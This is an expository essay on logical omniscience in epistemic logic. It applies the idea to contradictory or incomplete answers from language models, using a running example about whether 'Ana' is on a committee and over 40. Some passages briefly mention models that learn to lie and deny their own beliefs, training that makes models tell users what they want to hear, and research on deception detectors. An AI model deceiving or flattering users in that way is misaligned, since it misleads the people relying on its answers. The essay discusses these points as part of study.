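# Logical omniscience and apparent inconsistency in language model beliefs

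## How standard logic makes every believer logically omniscient

Logical omniscience is an idealisation in the standard logics of knowledge and belief. It means that believers believe everything that follows from their beliefs, as well as every truth of logic. No person comes close to this, and no computer can. Philosophers and logicians have debated what to do about it since the 1960s, mostly with people or abstract agents in mind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are a new kind of case because they answer questions on almost any subject and anyone can compare the answers.

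Suppose someone asks a language model whether Ana is on the committee, and it says she is. In a separate session, which carries nothing over from the first, it agrees that if Ana is on the committee, she is over 40. Let m stand for "Ana is on the committee", o for "Ana is over 40", and m → o for the conditional linking them. In a third session, someone asks about Ana's age. In the incomplete case, the model replies that it does not know whether she is over 40, although its two earlier answers imply that she is. In the contradictory case, it replies that she is 35, so its three answers cannot all be true.

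Parikh (2007), in *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?*, defines both conditions by what a believer says when asked. A belief state is incomplete when the believer says yes to some sentences but not to another that follows from them. It is incoherent when the believer says no to the sentence that follows, whether or not the believer has ever considered the sentences together. For now, we will assume that the answers about Ana show what the language model believes.

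### Consequence, consistency and closure

A claim follows from others, or is a logical consequence of them, when no possible situation makes the others all true and the claim false. A set of claims is consistent when at least one possible situation makes all of them true. Each notion can be defined using the other. For example, o follows from m and m → o exactly when m, m → o and ¬o ("Ana is not over 40") are inconsistent. A set of beliefs is closed, or has closure, when it contains everything that follows from its members.

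A set of claims can be inconsistent even if no two of them conflict. Johnson-Laird, Legrenzi and Girotto, in *How We Detect Logical Inconsistencies*, give an example based on the Chernobyl accident. It has three claims: if the reactor is intact, it is safe; if it is safe, no graphite lies outside it; and the reactor is intact and some graphite lies outside it. Any two of these claims are consistent. The contradictory Ana case has the same structure. She could be on the committee and 35 if the rule about age were false, and the rule could hold if she were 35 but not on the committee. A tester who compared the three answers only two at a time would miss the inconsistency.

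### Belief as truth in every open world

Most later work builds on the account of belief that the Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka gave in *Knowledge and Belief* (1962). Its central idea is that having information means ruling out possibilities. Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, gives the example of someone indoors who does not know whether it is raining, and so considers both rainy and dry situations possible. When they see rain through the window, they rule out the dry ones. Hintikka himself used "model sets", which are partial descriptions of possible worlds. He disliked the term "possible worlds", and in a later paper called it a symptom of "intellectual megalomania". Textbooks now use whole worlds, each of which settles every claim in the language as true or false.

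In the textbook logic of belief, a believer believes a claim when it is true in every world that the believer leaves open. Let Bp mean "the believer believes that p", and let sRt mean that the believer, in world s, leaves world t open. Bp is true at s if and only if p is true at every world t such that sRt.

With only m and o in play there are four worlds to consider. Logicians count a conditional as false only when its first part is true and its second part false, which gives this table:

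| World | m: on the committee | o: over 40 | m → o | Effect of believing m and m → o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | true | stays open |
| 2 | true | false | false | m → o rules it out |
| 3 | false | true | true | m rules it out |
| 4 | false | false | true | m rules it out |

Only world 1 remains. Ana is over 40 there, so o is true in every remaining world, and by the definition the language model believes o. The model has this belief as soon as it has the other two, without needing to draw an inference. On this account, a language model that believes m and m → o, but replies that it does not know whether Ana is over 40, is mistaken about its own beliefs.

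If the believer also holds that Ana is 35, and therefore ¬o, that rules out world 1, the last open world. Any claim is then true in every open world, just as "every unicorn in this room is white" is true of a room without unicorns. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* gives the general result that a believer who leaves no world open believes contradictions. Such a believer also believes everything else, for instance that Ana is 90 and that the committee does not exist. This is the counterpart, for belief, of the classical rule that anything follows from an inconsistency.

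People with inconsistent beliefs do not go on to believe everything. Parikh remarks that someone may hold that all men are equal, that Gandhi and Hitler were men, and that Gandhi and Hitler were not equal, and still not agree that pigs fly. Such a person is incoherent, but avoids that conclusion because they are also incomplete, meaning that they do not follow their beliefs to all their consequences.

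### The forms of omniscience

"Logical omniscience" refers to several conditions, each of which can be proved from the standard definition of belief in a line or two. Weaker versions of the theory can keep some of these conditions and drop others.

- Belief in all logical truths. A logical truth such as "Ana is over 40 or she is not" is true in every world, so it is true in every world that anyone leaves open. Length makes no difference: the believer believes a tautology a thousand pages long just as it believes this one.
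- Closure under logical consequence. Suppose q follows from claims that the believer believes. Every open world makes those claims true, and any world that does so makes q true. So q is true in every open world.
- Closure under believed implication. If the believer believes p and also p → q, both are true in each open world, and q has to be true wherever both are. This is the condition that the Ana case turns on.
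- Closure under equivalence. Logically equivalent claims are true in exactly the same worlds, so a believer believes both or neither.
- Closure under conjunction. A world makes "p and q" true just when it makes p true and makes q true. Whoever believes the conjunction therefore believes each half, and whoever believes each half believes the conjunction.

Jago's list of seven conditions, which concerns knowledge, adds closure under disjunction: whoever knows p also knows "p or q", for any q. Jago ranks closure under consequence as the strongest condition, since it implies the rest. For arguments with finitely many premises, it also follows from two of the others, belief in all logical truths and closure under believed implication. Suppose someone believes m and m → o. The sentence m → ((m → o) → o) is a logical truth, so they believe it too. Because they believe m, closure under believed implication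 gives (m → o) → o. Because they believe m → o, a second application gives o. The same method works for any finite number of premises, so dropping closure under consequence while keeping these two conditions makes no difference for such arguments.

The results are least plausible when the consequences are remote. Parikh points out that anyone who knows the axioms of Peano arithmetic, the usual axioms for the whole numbers, would know all its theorems. Closure under equivalence causes a different problem, which arises even when the proof is short. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker. William III of England could well have believed that England could avoid a war with France. That claim is logically equivalent to a longer one: England can avoid a war with France, and either it can avoid a nuclear war with France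 or it cannot. So on the standard account William believed the longer claim too, about two and a half centuries before anyone built a nuclear weapon. But he lacked the concept of nuclear war, which he would have needed to believe it.

Closure under conjunction matters a good deal for language models, though it seems the most harmless of the five. The model affirmed m in one session and m → o in another, and the possible-worlds account combines the two automatically because every belief rules out worlds from the same collection. A believer might not combine them. Johnson-Laird and colleagues suggest that people keep their beliefs in separate sets, so each set could be consistent even if it conflicts with another.

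None of the five conditions forbids contradictory beliefs. Beliefs can be false, and the definition alone allows them to exclude every world. To rule out contradictory beliefs, logicians add the assumption that the believer always leaves at least one world open. They call the corresponding principle D and write it Bp → ¬B¬p, meaning that whoever believes a claim does not also believe its negation. Knowledge doesn't need this added assumption because what a person knows is true, so their knowledge never excludes the actual world.

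Of the two cases illustrated by the replies about Ana, the incomplete one cannot occur on the standard account, with or without D. The contradictory one cannot occur if D holds, and if D fails, a language model with contradictory beliefs believes everything. Neither version of the account allows a believer to get Ana's age wrong and still answer other questions sensibly.

### Why no finite reasoner fits

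Checking beliefs for consistency with a truth table, the simplest test, can take longer than the age of the universe, even though consistency sounds like a modest demand beside knowing all of arithmetic. The table lists every way of making the basic claims true or false, and the beliefs are consistent if they all come out true on at least one line. Two basic claims give the four lines of the Ana table, three give eight, and n independent claims give 2ⁿ. In *Undebuggability and Cognitive Science*, Cherniak (1988) imagines an ideal computer that checks one line in the time light takes to cross a proton. If it had been running since the big bang, for which Cherniak allows 20 billion years, it would have checked fewer than 2 × 10⁴¹ lines. A set of beliefs with 138 independent claims needs more than 3 × 10⁴¹.

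The exact age of the universe hardly matters, because every added claim doubles the table. With the current figure of 13.8 billion years, the smallest set the computer could not check has 137 claims instead of 138. A human mind holds far more than that. Cherniak's rough inventory, which includes vocabulary, remembered episodes and motor skills, comes to about three million items.

Truth tables are a crude method, and existing software settles many formulas far larger than these, but nobody has found a method that is fast on every formula. Deciding whether some assignment of truth and falsity makes a formula true is called the satisfiability problem. Anyone given the right line of the table can check it quickly, but finding that line seems to be hard. Most computer scientists expect that no algorithm can solve every instance in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size,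 such as its square or cube. This is the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which remains unproved. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* explains that the evidence most often cited for it is the failure of long efforts to find such algorithms. Checking for consequences is no easier in general, since q follows from a set of beliefs exactly when adding ¬q makes the set inconsistent.

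The discussion so far covers claims joined by "and", "or", "not" and "if". For beliefs that also contain words like "every" and "some", combined with predicates and relations, Alonzo Church proved in the 1930s that no algorithm can decide in every case whether one claim follows from others. Cherniak observes that the ideal agent of standard theories of rationality would need to do what no algorithm can, and reports finding no earlier discussion of the point.

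These results show that no physical reasoner can be logically omniscient. They are less useful for explaining particular failures, and Parikh objects to using them for that purpose. Complexity theory measures the difficulty of infinite families of questions, but Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, is a single question. If the conjecture is true, some sound formal system has it as an axiom and can prove it very briefly. Yet nobody knows whether it is true, and the difficulty of a whole family of questions doesn't explain why this one remains unanswered.

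The Ana case supports Parikh with a much smaller problem. Its table has only four lines, so the difficulty of checking 2¹³⁸ possibilities can't be why a language model misses o or denies it. People also make mistakes on very small problems. Johnson-Laird and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants judged whether three sentences about a chair could all be true. In one version, the chair was unsaleable if and only if it was inelegant, inelegant if and only if it was unstable, and either saleable or stable or both. The first possibility that comes to mind (unsaleable, inelegant, unstable) conflicts with the last sentence, so the participant has to find the other one, in which the chair is saleable, elegant and stable. Participants were right 39% of the time on problems of this sort, against 97% on problems where the first possibility fitted. The full table for three properties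 has only eight lines, so its size can't account for the errors. The possibilities participants had in mind when they judged seem to have mattered more.

### The defence that it is an idealisation

Hintikka noticed the problem in 1962, though not under its present name, and did not think it was a reason to change the rules. According to Jago, his answer was that the rules concern what a person can defend. Suppose Ben says that he knows m and knows m → o, but does not know whether o. Someone could take him through an argument for o that he would accept, and it would then be irrational for him to keep saying that he did not know. Hintikka called such a combination of statements indefensible, though it can still be true of someone.

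The philosopher Roderick Chisholm thought Hintikka applied the word "indefensible" to the wrong thing. The statement that Ben has missed a consequence may be accurate, and any fault lies in Ben's having missed it. Jago's own objection is more fundamental. If indefensibility depends on arguments that the person would accept, it does not match Hintikka's logic, because some sentences are too long for anyone to parse and some people reject certain steps of classical logic on principle. If it requires only that a proof exists, it matches the logic exactly but does not justify it, because crediting people with a conclusion just because it has a proof is what needed defending.

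On a more modest defence, which has lasted better, the theory describes implicit belief, meaning whatever follows from the information a believer has, whether or not the believer has drawn the conclusion. This reading is often harmless in computer science, where much of the later work took place, because an engineer may want to know what follows from the information in a system regardless of how long the system would take to work it out. It is also useful for the Ana case. The possible-worlds account specifies what the language model's first two answers commit it to, and without some such standard nobody could call "I do not know" a missed consequence or "35" a conflict.

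But the possible-worlds account does not describe explicit belief, the part of implicit belief that the believer also has in mind. Ordinary speech distinguishes the two, though not sharply. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) note that people who can say at once whether Copenhagen is north of Rome will claim to have known it for years, even if they never considered the question before. Most people have to work out whether 97 is a prime number, and the longer they take, the less inclined they are to say that they knew all along. The possible-worlds account does not allow for such differences of degree, or for working something out at all. It implies that mathematicians who read the first proof of Fermat's Last Theorem learned nothing from it if they already knew the axioms it rests on.

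According to Kubyshkina and Petrolo, a better theory must strike a balance. It should not credit a believer with more inferences than a real one could make with limited attention, time and memory, but it should still credit the believer with those that anyone could reasonably expect. A theory that credited believers with no consequences of their beliefs would never credit them with too many, but it would be useless for predicting what a person or a language model will say next.

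By 1975 Hintikka had come to think that part of the theory had to be given up. Jago reports his diagnosis as four statements that cannot all be true: (1) a person knows a claim when it is true in every world they leave open; (2) some people know a claim without knowing one of its consequences; (3) a claim is logically true when it is true in every possible world; and (4) every world that a person leaves open is logically possible. Hintikka took the second as fact and gave up the fourth, because people who cannot work out all the consequences of what they know may have to consider options that look possible but contain a hidden contradiction. Other repairs change the first statement. Some add that the claim must belong to an awareness set, the sentences the believer is aware of, and others give one believer several separate sets of open worlds.

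## When contradictory answers amount to incoherent belief

The same bad answer about Ana could come from a language model in any of four conditions.

- Undrawn consequence. The model believes that Ana is on the committee, and that if she is, she is over 40, but it has not inferred that she is over 40. This fits the incomplete case, where it replies that it does not know.
- Divided belief. The model's beliefs come in separate parts, each consistent, and different questions make different parts active. Questions about the committee draw on a part that contains m and m → o, while a question about Ana's age draws on a part in which she is 35.
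- Incoherent belief. The model believes m, m → o and that Ana is 35. It has the conflict in view and keeps all three beliefs anyway.
- No settled belief. The reply depends on the random sampling that picks each word, on how the user worded the question, or on a role the model has taken on. If the user asked again, the model might say 52.

Failing to draw the consequences of one's beliefs and having divided beliefs are both forms of bounded awareness. In either condition, a believer may be entirely sensible about whatever it is considering. The conditions can also occur in the same model, which could have a stable belief about the committee but no settled belief about Ana's age.

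A language model may really have no settled belief on a question. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) notes that changing the context easily changes what a model seems to believe, and that models readily take a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If the user in the third session had mentioned writing a story about a young politician called Ana, the model might have given "35" as part of the story, in which case it would not conflict with the earlier answers.

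### Whether there is a belief at all

Researchers disagree about whether language models believe anything. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) asked 105 people, most of them philosophers or computer scientists, the related question of whether models know anything. Among the philosophers, 54% said current models do not and 11% said they do. Among the computer scientists, 31% said no and 34% said yes.

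One approach attributes beliefs based only on behaviour. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes the interpretationist view, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires if and only if assuming that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. For example, a model that believes Ana is on the committee should include her when asked to invite the members. But the view has trouble with contradictions because it predicts behaviour by assuming rationality. It is hard to say whether a rational system would invite Ana to a dinner for the over-40s if it believed both that she was over 40 and that she was 35.

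The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever are much more willing to attribute beliefs to models. They argue that answering a question is an act that makes sense only against a background of beliefs and intentions, so anyone who grants that a model answers questions should also grant that it has beliefs (reported in Millière and Buckner 2026, *The Philosophy of Language Models*).

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) take a different approach, based on what a belief is supposed to do. They assume for the sake of argument that a model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether any of those states are beliefs.

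1. Truth is the standard of correctness for belief. If someone falsely believes that they are the head chef at a French restaurant, the belief is defective because it is false. Nothing is wrong with falsely imagining it.
2. The standard of correctness for a model's internal states depends on what the model is supposed to do.
3. Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, gives the model one task. It must assign probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word) that match the training text.
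4. So an internal state of a purely pre-trained model does its job if it helps to match the text, whether or not it is true. It is not a belief.
5. Later training can add truth as an aim. Human raters may reward truthful answers, for example, and training then favours internal states that contribute to truthfulness. Those states can be beliefs.
6. Inconsistent beliefs cannot all be true, so a system whose beliefs aim at truth ought to have consistent ones.

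A purely pre-trained model is therefore arational: the norms of rationality do not apply to it, just as they do not apply to a toaster. An irrational believer, by contrast, is subject to those norms but fails to meet them. If the model that answered the questions about Ana is purely pre-trained, its contradictory answers are not irrational.

The fourth step holds even for a model that has built an accurate picture of the world in order to predict text, because a simpler, false picture would serve that purpose better if it predicted the text better. Against sceptics who say that a text predictor cannot really know anything, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, warn against inferring how a system works from the goal of its training. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helped.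 Hofweber and colleagues can accept this point, since they allow that a pre-trained model may track the truth. But the comparison with evolution also makes their second premise harder to defend. Selection for descendants did not prevent truth from becoming the standard for human beliefs, so it is unclear why selection for matching text should prevent it in a model.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge a gap in the fifth step. Raters reward answers they believe are true, but those answers may be false. The training method also rewards other qualities, and Herrmann and Levinstein say that it partly makes models better at telling users what they want to hear. The conclusion is therefore only that models trained for truthfulness might well have beliefs.

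Even in those models, contradictory answers are hard to interpret, because pre-training and later training have conflicting effects. Suppose an old web page gives Ana's age as 35 and a newer one lists her on the committee. A model that learned both pages faithfully would have succeeded at pre-training but violated the norm of consistency. Hofweber and colleagues propose to distinguish the effect of matching the training text from the effect of rational norms by training models from scratch on text whose inconsistency they control. In their first results, a model's internal probabilities tracked the amount of incoherence in its training text, which they take largely as a sign that rational norms are having an effect. But a model that merely matched its text would show the same pattern, so the result does not favour either explanation.

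### Measuring strength of belief

Beliefs also vary in strength. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a language model has no obvious place to look one up. It assigns probabilities to tokens, while credences attach to whole claims. Hofweber and colleagues bridge the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and adding up the probabilities of all the replies that amount to agreement. They call the total as(p), for assent, and the corresponding total for disagreement ds(p), for dissent. The credence is

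cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

Suppose the model is asked whether Ana is over 40. It gives "yes" a probability of 0.40 and other forms of agreement 0.08, and it gives "no" 0.10 and other forms of disagreement 0.02. The remaining 0.40 goes to evasions, such as saying it cannot discuss private individuals. Then as(o) is 0.48, ds(o) is 0.12, and the credence is 0.48/0.60, or 0.8. If we used the probability of "yes" alone as the credence, the model would seem more doubtful than not, simply because it often avoids the question.

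The definition allows incoherent credences. If someone asks the same model whether Ana is *not* over 40, it might divide its probability equally between agreement and disagreement, giving it a credence of 0.5 in ¬o. Its credences in o and ¬o would then add up to 1.3, but probability theory requires them to add up to 1. Hofweber and colleagues leave that requirement out of the definition because they regard it as a demand on rational believers that a particular model may fail to meet.

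The case for the demand is based on accuracy. The Brier score, a standard measure of inaccuracy, is the sum of the squared distances between each credence and the truth (1 for a true claim, 0 for a false one). With credences of 0.8 in o and 0.5 in ¬o, the score is 0.29 if Ana is over 40 and 0.89 if she is not. Lowering each credence by 0.15, to 0.65 and 0.35, makes them add up to 1. The scores fall to 0.245 and 0.845, so the new credences are more accurate in both cases. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that for any credences that break the laws of probability, some others obey them and are more accurate whatever the facts are. Arguments from betting support a similar conclusion. Joyce's argument applies only to a believer that aims at accuracy, so Hofweber and colleagues do not extend it to purely pre-trained models.

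They describe what the formula measures as revealed belief. If a model has learned to lie, it will deny things it believes, and the formula will assign those beliefs a low credence. Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street, whose work Millière and Buckner discuss, make the more basic objection that nobody has shown how to get from the probability of a string of words to confidence in the claim those words express. A model might give "yes" a high probability because people who ask such questions usually want agreement. Other methods have problems too. Random sampling affects the confidence a model states in words, and asking a question repeatedly and counting the answers gives results that depend on the sampling settings the user chooses.

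### Whether belief requires coherence

Herrmann and Levinstein look for beliefs in a model's internal activations instead of in its answers. They set four standards that a pattern in these activations should meet to count as belief-like. Researchers read such patterns with a separate program called a probe.

- Accuracy: the pattern marks mostly true claims as true, at least on subjects where the model ought to know the answers.
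- Coherence: the resulting beliefs are close to consistent, extend to combinations such as "p and q", and stay the same when someone rephrases a claim without changing its meaning.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading the pattern works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the pattern when producing its output. If researchers alter the pattern for "umbrellas help keep people dry", the model should give worse advice about what to take out in the rain.

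If only coherent states count as beliefs, as the coherence standard requires, no model could have incoherent beliefs, and the contradictory answers about Ana would show that the model had no beliefs. Fierro and colleagues formulate a definition for one theory of knowledge that has this result. On that definition, a model believes p in the full sense only if it is confident of p, also believes everything that follows from p, and believes nothing that implies ¬p. This reintroduces logical omniscience as a requirement for belief. In the incomplete case, if the model is confident of the conjunction of m and m → o, it fails the second condition because it does not believe o. In the contradictory case, it fails the third because Ana's being 35 and the conditional together imply that she is not on the committee.

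Fierro and colleagues tested Llama-3, an openly available model from Meta. Its answers were that platypuses are mammals, that mammals do not lay eggs, and that platypuses do. Fierro and colleagues concluded that the model did not believe, in the full sense, that platypuses are mammals. The example is weak evidence of a contradiction, because people say that mammals do not lay eggs much as they say that birds fly, allowing for exceptions. When Fierro and colleagues asked the model to explain step by step, its answer was that platypuses are mammals even though they lack some of the usual features.

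Herrmann and Levinstein avoid the extreme result by making coherence a matter of degree. They point out that people are not perfectly coherent either, but are coherent enough for talk of their beliefs to be useful. This seems right for a case like Ana's. If a model contradicts itself about almost everything, it is best described as having no settled beliefs. If it contradicts itself only about one committee member, its other answers are consistent enough for someone to attribute beliefs to it and then ask whether its beliefs about that member conflict.

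Apparent incoherence may also come from a faulty probe. Herrmann and Levinstein re-examined probes that had scored above 80% at telling true sentences from false ones. When they added negated sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy on a set of common facts fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had probably learned something that correlated with truth in the original sentences, so the result does not show that the model believed both that Paris was the capital of France and that it was not. Coherence alone cannot identify beliefs either, because other properties have the same logical structure. For example, the property of being believed by most Westerners may be nearly as consistent across a set of sentences as the property of being true.

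### Consistent authors and an inconsistent model

Contradictions can arise in a model even when no author in its training text contradicts themselves. Betz and Richardson (2022), in *Judgment aggregation, discursive dilemma and reflective equilibrium*, suggest that pre-training works somewhat like a vote. For each sentence, the model's confidence follows the share of authors who present it as true. Suppose that three authors have written about Ana:

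| | m: on the committee | m → o | o: over 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Author 2 | yes | no | no |
| Author 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each author is consistent. Author 2, for instance, thinks that Ana is on the committee (m) and is not over 40 (¬o), and so rejects m → o. But the majority accepts m and m → o and rejects o, which is the contradictory Ana case. Voting theorists call this a discursive dilemma. It can happen only when three or more claims are inconsistent together but any smaller selection of them is consistent, as with m, m → o and ¬o.

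Betz and Richardson tested the idea with a made-up language in which authors could say only that one of 200 individuals stood in a certain relation to another, such as being taller. They simulated 120 societies of 5, 15 or 25 authors, each with a consistent ranking, and trained a new model on the 101,000 short texts each society produced. Where more than two-thirds of the authors had a view and could express it, the model's degrees of belief stayed close to the vote, with a mean squared difference of 0.010 to 0.024. Where no author could, the difference was between 0.117 and 0.197. Some models broke the rules of ranking in as many as one in five of the cases tested, for example by putting A above B, B above C and C above A. Models broke them more often when their society's votes did, but the correlation was 0.54, which leaves much of the variation unexplained.

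Some of these violations are coherent by the laws of probability. Betz and Richardson take three claims that cannot all be true and count a violation when the two lowest degrees of belief add up to more than 1. One of their examples is 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8. Since at least one of the claims must be false, the probabilities that they are false must add up to at least 1. Here those probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which add up to exactly 1, so the credences are coherent. The votes about Ana also give coherent credences. If a model has credences of 2/3 in m, 2/3 in m → o and 1/3 in o, these are the average of three consistent opinions, and such an average always obeys the laws of probability. The contradiction appears when each question has to be answered yes or no.

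In a second experiment, Betz and Richardson had the models write texts that drew conclusions from their own strongest beliefs, and then trained the models on those texts. In one group, violations fell from about 15% to less than 4%. Further training on the original texts did not help nearly as much. The models sometimes wrote down conclusions they had given low credence, and training on those conclusions changed their beliefs. This fits bounded awareness better than incoherent belief, because spelling out consequences was enough to remove most of the conflicts. Still, the training procedure made these changes without the models first identifying a conflict. Betz and Richardson also leave open whether votes explain contradictions in models trained on ordinary language, where authors disagree about much more than rankings.

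### What a limited reasoner owes

If a language model has beliefs and its answers reveal them, its failure to be logically omniscient may still be excusable. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued that nobody should even try to believe all the consequences of what they believe. *In Defense of Clutter* (Balcerak Jackson, DiDomenico and Lota, 2022) quotes his principle of clutter avoidance: "one should not clutter one's mind with trivialities". From "Ana is on the committee" it follows that Ana or Bob is on the committee, that Ana or Bob or Carla is, and so on without end. Storing such claims would waste the mind's limited resources. Harman (1984) applied the principle only to explicit beliefs, since any number of implicit ones can follow from what a person believes without taking up room.

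He also distinguished logic from reasoning. Modus ponens, the rule that takes us from m and m → o to o, has no exceptions as a principle of logic. But a person who believes m and m → o, and then sees a birth certificate showing that Ana is 35, should give up m or the conditional rather than conclude that she is over 40. So a model that replies "35" may be giving its best-supported answer, and the mistake may be in one of its earlier answers.

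Harman's own rule is weaker than closure. In *Change in View* (1986, online edition 2012), he proposed that the fact that one's beliefs immediately imply a claim *can* be a reason to believe it. That is enough to criticise the incomplete answer in some circumstances. Once a user has asked about Ana's age, whether she is over 40 is no longer a triviality, and the implication takes one step. Avoiding clutter would be no defence for a model that had m and m → o in front of it and still said that it did not know. It would be a much better defence for a model that had not worked out Ana's age before anyone asked.

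Other philosophers have tried to state a firmer connection between logic and what people ought to believe, called a bridge principle. Steinberger's *Consequence and Normative Guidance* argues that such a principle can meet Harman's challenge. Proposed principles differ in how strong an obligation they impose and on what basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normative Status of Logic* observes that it would be odd if merely having *a reason* to believe something meant that one *ought* to believe its consequences, because the conclusion would then have better support than the premise. Another way to weaken closure is to restrict it to consequences that the believer recognises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Closure Principles* gives a version for knowledge, in which people know whatever they know to follow from something else they know. This principle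 is still controversial, but it does not require anyone to know all of arithmetic.

Consistency seems a more reasonable demand than closure, since it requires no new beliefs. Yet Harman held that even "Avoid inconsistency!" has exceptions. Someone who discovers a conflict may have neither the time nor the ability to find out which belief is wrong, and dropping all of them would mean losing several good ones. Johnston (2022), in *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning*, similarly argues that it is generally better to draw on an inconsistent system of beliefs than to force consistency on the whole system.

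Cherniak, who calculated how long a full consistency check would take, proposed a standard that a finite reasoner could meet. His 1986 book *Minimal Rationality* argues that believers must make some, but not all, of the sound inferences that are useful to them, and must sometimes remove inconsistencies among their beliefs. A believer who never did either would not count as having beliefs at all. Both Ana cases are compatible with this standard, because a model can miss one inference or contradict itself once and still be minimally rational, provided that it often gets such things right. An obvious objection is that "some" is vague and excuses almost any particular failure. Cherniak partly answers this by pointing out that people can think about only a small part of what they remember at any one time, so it is fair to expect more consistency among beliefs that are active together than among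 all those in storage.

The preface paradox, which David Makinson published in 1965, raises a harder problem because it doesn't depend on limits of time or memory. An author has checked every claim in a long book and believes each one. She also knows that such books nearly always contain errors, so she writes in the preface that this one surely does too. Her beliefs cannot all be true, and she can see this. Yet she seems more reasonable than an author who claims to have made no mistakes.

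Suppose that the book makes 300 independent claims and she gives each a credence of 0.99. Her credence that all 300 are true should be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so she should be 95% confident that there is an error somewhere. These credences are coherent. If belief is just high credence, she can believe each claim without believing that they are all true, so belief is not closed under conjunction. Another reply is that beliefs must be consistent, so she doesn't outright believe everything she wrote. She thinks each claim is very likely, which is enough for writing it down. On a third view, she should say only that an error is probable, without believing that there is one. All three replies are compatible with her credences but differ on when a high credence amounts to belief.

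A confident model could not use this defence in the Ana case, because the set of claims is too small. At least one of m, m → o and ¬o is false, so if the model's credences are coherent, the probabilities it gives to each claim being false must add up to at least 1. They would add up to less than 1 if it gave each claim a credence above 2/3. More generally, if believing a claim requires a credence of at least 0.9, a believer with coherent credences can have inconsistent beliefs only when the conflict involves ten or more claims. The three authors in the voting example produce credences of exactly 2/3, the highest that all three claims can share.

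### Two uses of the word "incoherent"

Some of the disagreement about contradictory answers comes from using "incoherent" in two ways. In the strict sense, which Parikh's definition follows, any inconsistent set of beliefs is incoherent. This sense is useful for measuring inconsistency, because a tester who is willing to treat the answers as beliefs only has to compare them. By this standard, the contradictory Ana case is incoherent, and so is the preface's author.

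On the narrower usage, a believer is incoherent only if it knowingly keeps contradictory beliefs. This is closer to what people usually mean by "irrational". Someone who has forgotten an old belief that conflicts with a new one has made a mistake, but we would not normally call them irrational unless they ignored the conflict after someone pointed it out. The preface author is also incoherent in this sense if she really believes everything she wrote, so knowingly keeping contradictory beliefs is not always unreasonable. The preface author's excuse does not apply to three confident answers about one woman's age.

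To have a conflict in view, a language model must do more than learn each of the claims during training. Joint presentation, which puts all three claims in one context, gives the model the opportunity to notice the conflict, but it may still fail to connect them. If the model replied that the claims cannot all be true and then continued to affirm each of them, that would be better evidence that it had the conflict in view. The three separate sessions about Ana provide no such evidence, because the model never had more than one of the claims in its context.

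## Awareness logics and the consequences a believer has not drawn

A language model that has never combined m and m → o still has the information that Ana is over 40. The computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a logic for this gap between having information and using it in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief* (1984), which replaces the standard account's single belief operator with two. Implicit belief keeps the possible-worlds definition, but explicit belief needs its own definition.

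For that definition Levesque used "situations" in place of worlds. A situation can leave a claim unsettled, and it can also support a claim both as true and as false. A believer explicitly believes whatever every open situation supports as true. For example, a situation might support m both as true and as false, and leave Ana's age unsettled. It then supports both m and "not m". Because it supports "not m", it also supports m → o, which logicians read as "not m, or o". But it doesn't support o. So a believer who leaves this situation open can explicitly believe m and m → o without believing o.

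This gives the right answer about Ana for an odd reason. Any situation that supports both m and m → o must support either o or the contradiction "m and not m". The language model could therefore fail to infer Ana's age only by treating as possible a situation in which she both is and is not on the committee. Failing to put two facts together shouldn't require allowing for a contradiction. A survey page from 1994, *Levesque – belief and awareness*, lists other objections. The logic at first could not express "every" and "some", and did not seem to allow beliefs about beliefs. Situations are, if anything, more mysterious than possible worlds. In some circumstances, the logic still overestimates how well people reason.

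*Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (Fagin and Halpern, 1985) presented three logics for believers who are not logically omniscient. One extends Levesque's system to several believers and to beliefs about beliefs, and another divides a single believer's beliefs into clusters that may contradict each other. The other, the logic of general awareness, keeps ordinary, consistent worlds and adds a list of the sentences the believer is aware of. Fagin and Halpern developed it further in a 1987 journal article.

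### An awareness set at each world

The logic keeps the standard account's worlds and definition of Bp, but B now stands for implicit belief. It also adds two definitions.

1. Give each world s an awareness set A(s), which can be any set of sentences. Let Ap mean "the believer has p in view". Ap is true at s if and only if p belongs to A(s).
2. Let Ep mean "the believer explicitly believes p". Ep is true if and only if Bp and Ap are both true.

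Giordani, in *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief*, describes explicit belief as implicit belief plus awareness. The awareness set contains sentences, not sets of worlds, so it can include one of two equivalent sentences without the other.

No published work appears to fit an awareness logic to a language model, so applying one to Ana's case is a reconstruction. Suppose the model's information rules out every world except world 1, where Ana is on the committee and over 40, and its awareness set contains only m and m → o.

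| Claim | True in every open world | In the awareness set | Explicitly believed |
|---|---|---|---|
| m: on the committee | yes | yes | yes |
| m → o | yes | yes | yes |
| o: over 40 | yes | no | no |
| ¬o: not over 40 | no | no | no |

The model explicitly believes the two premises but not the conclusion, so its beliefs are incomplete. It doesn't need to treat any contradictory situation as possible.

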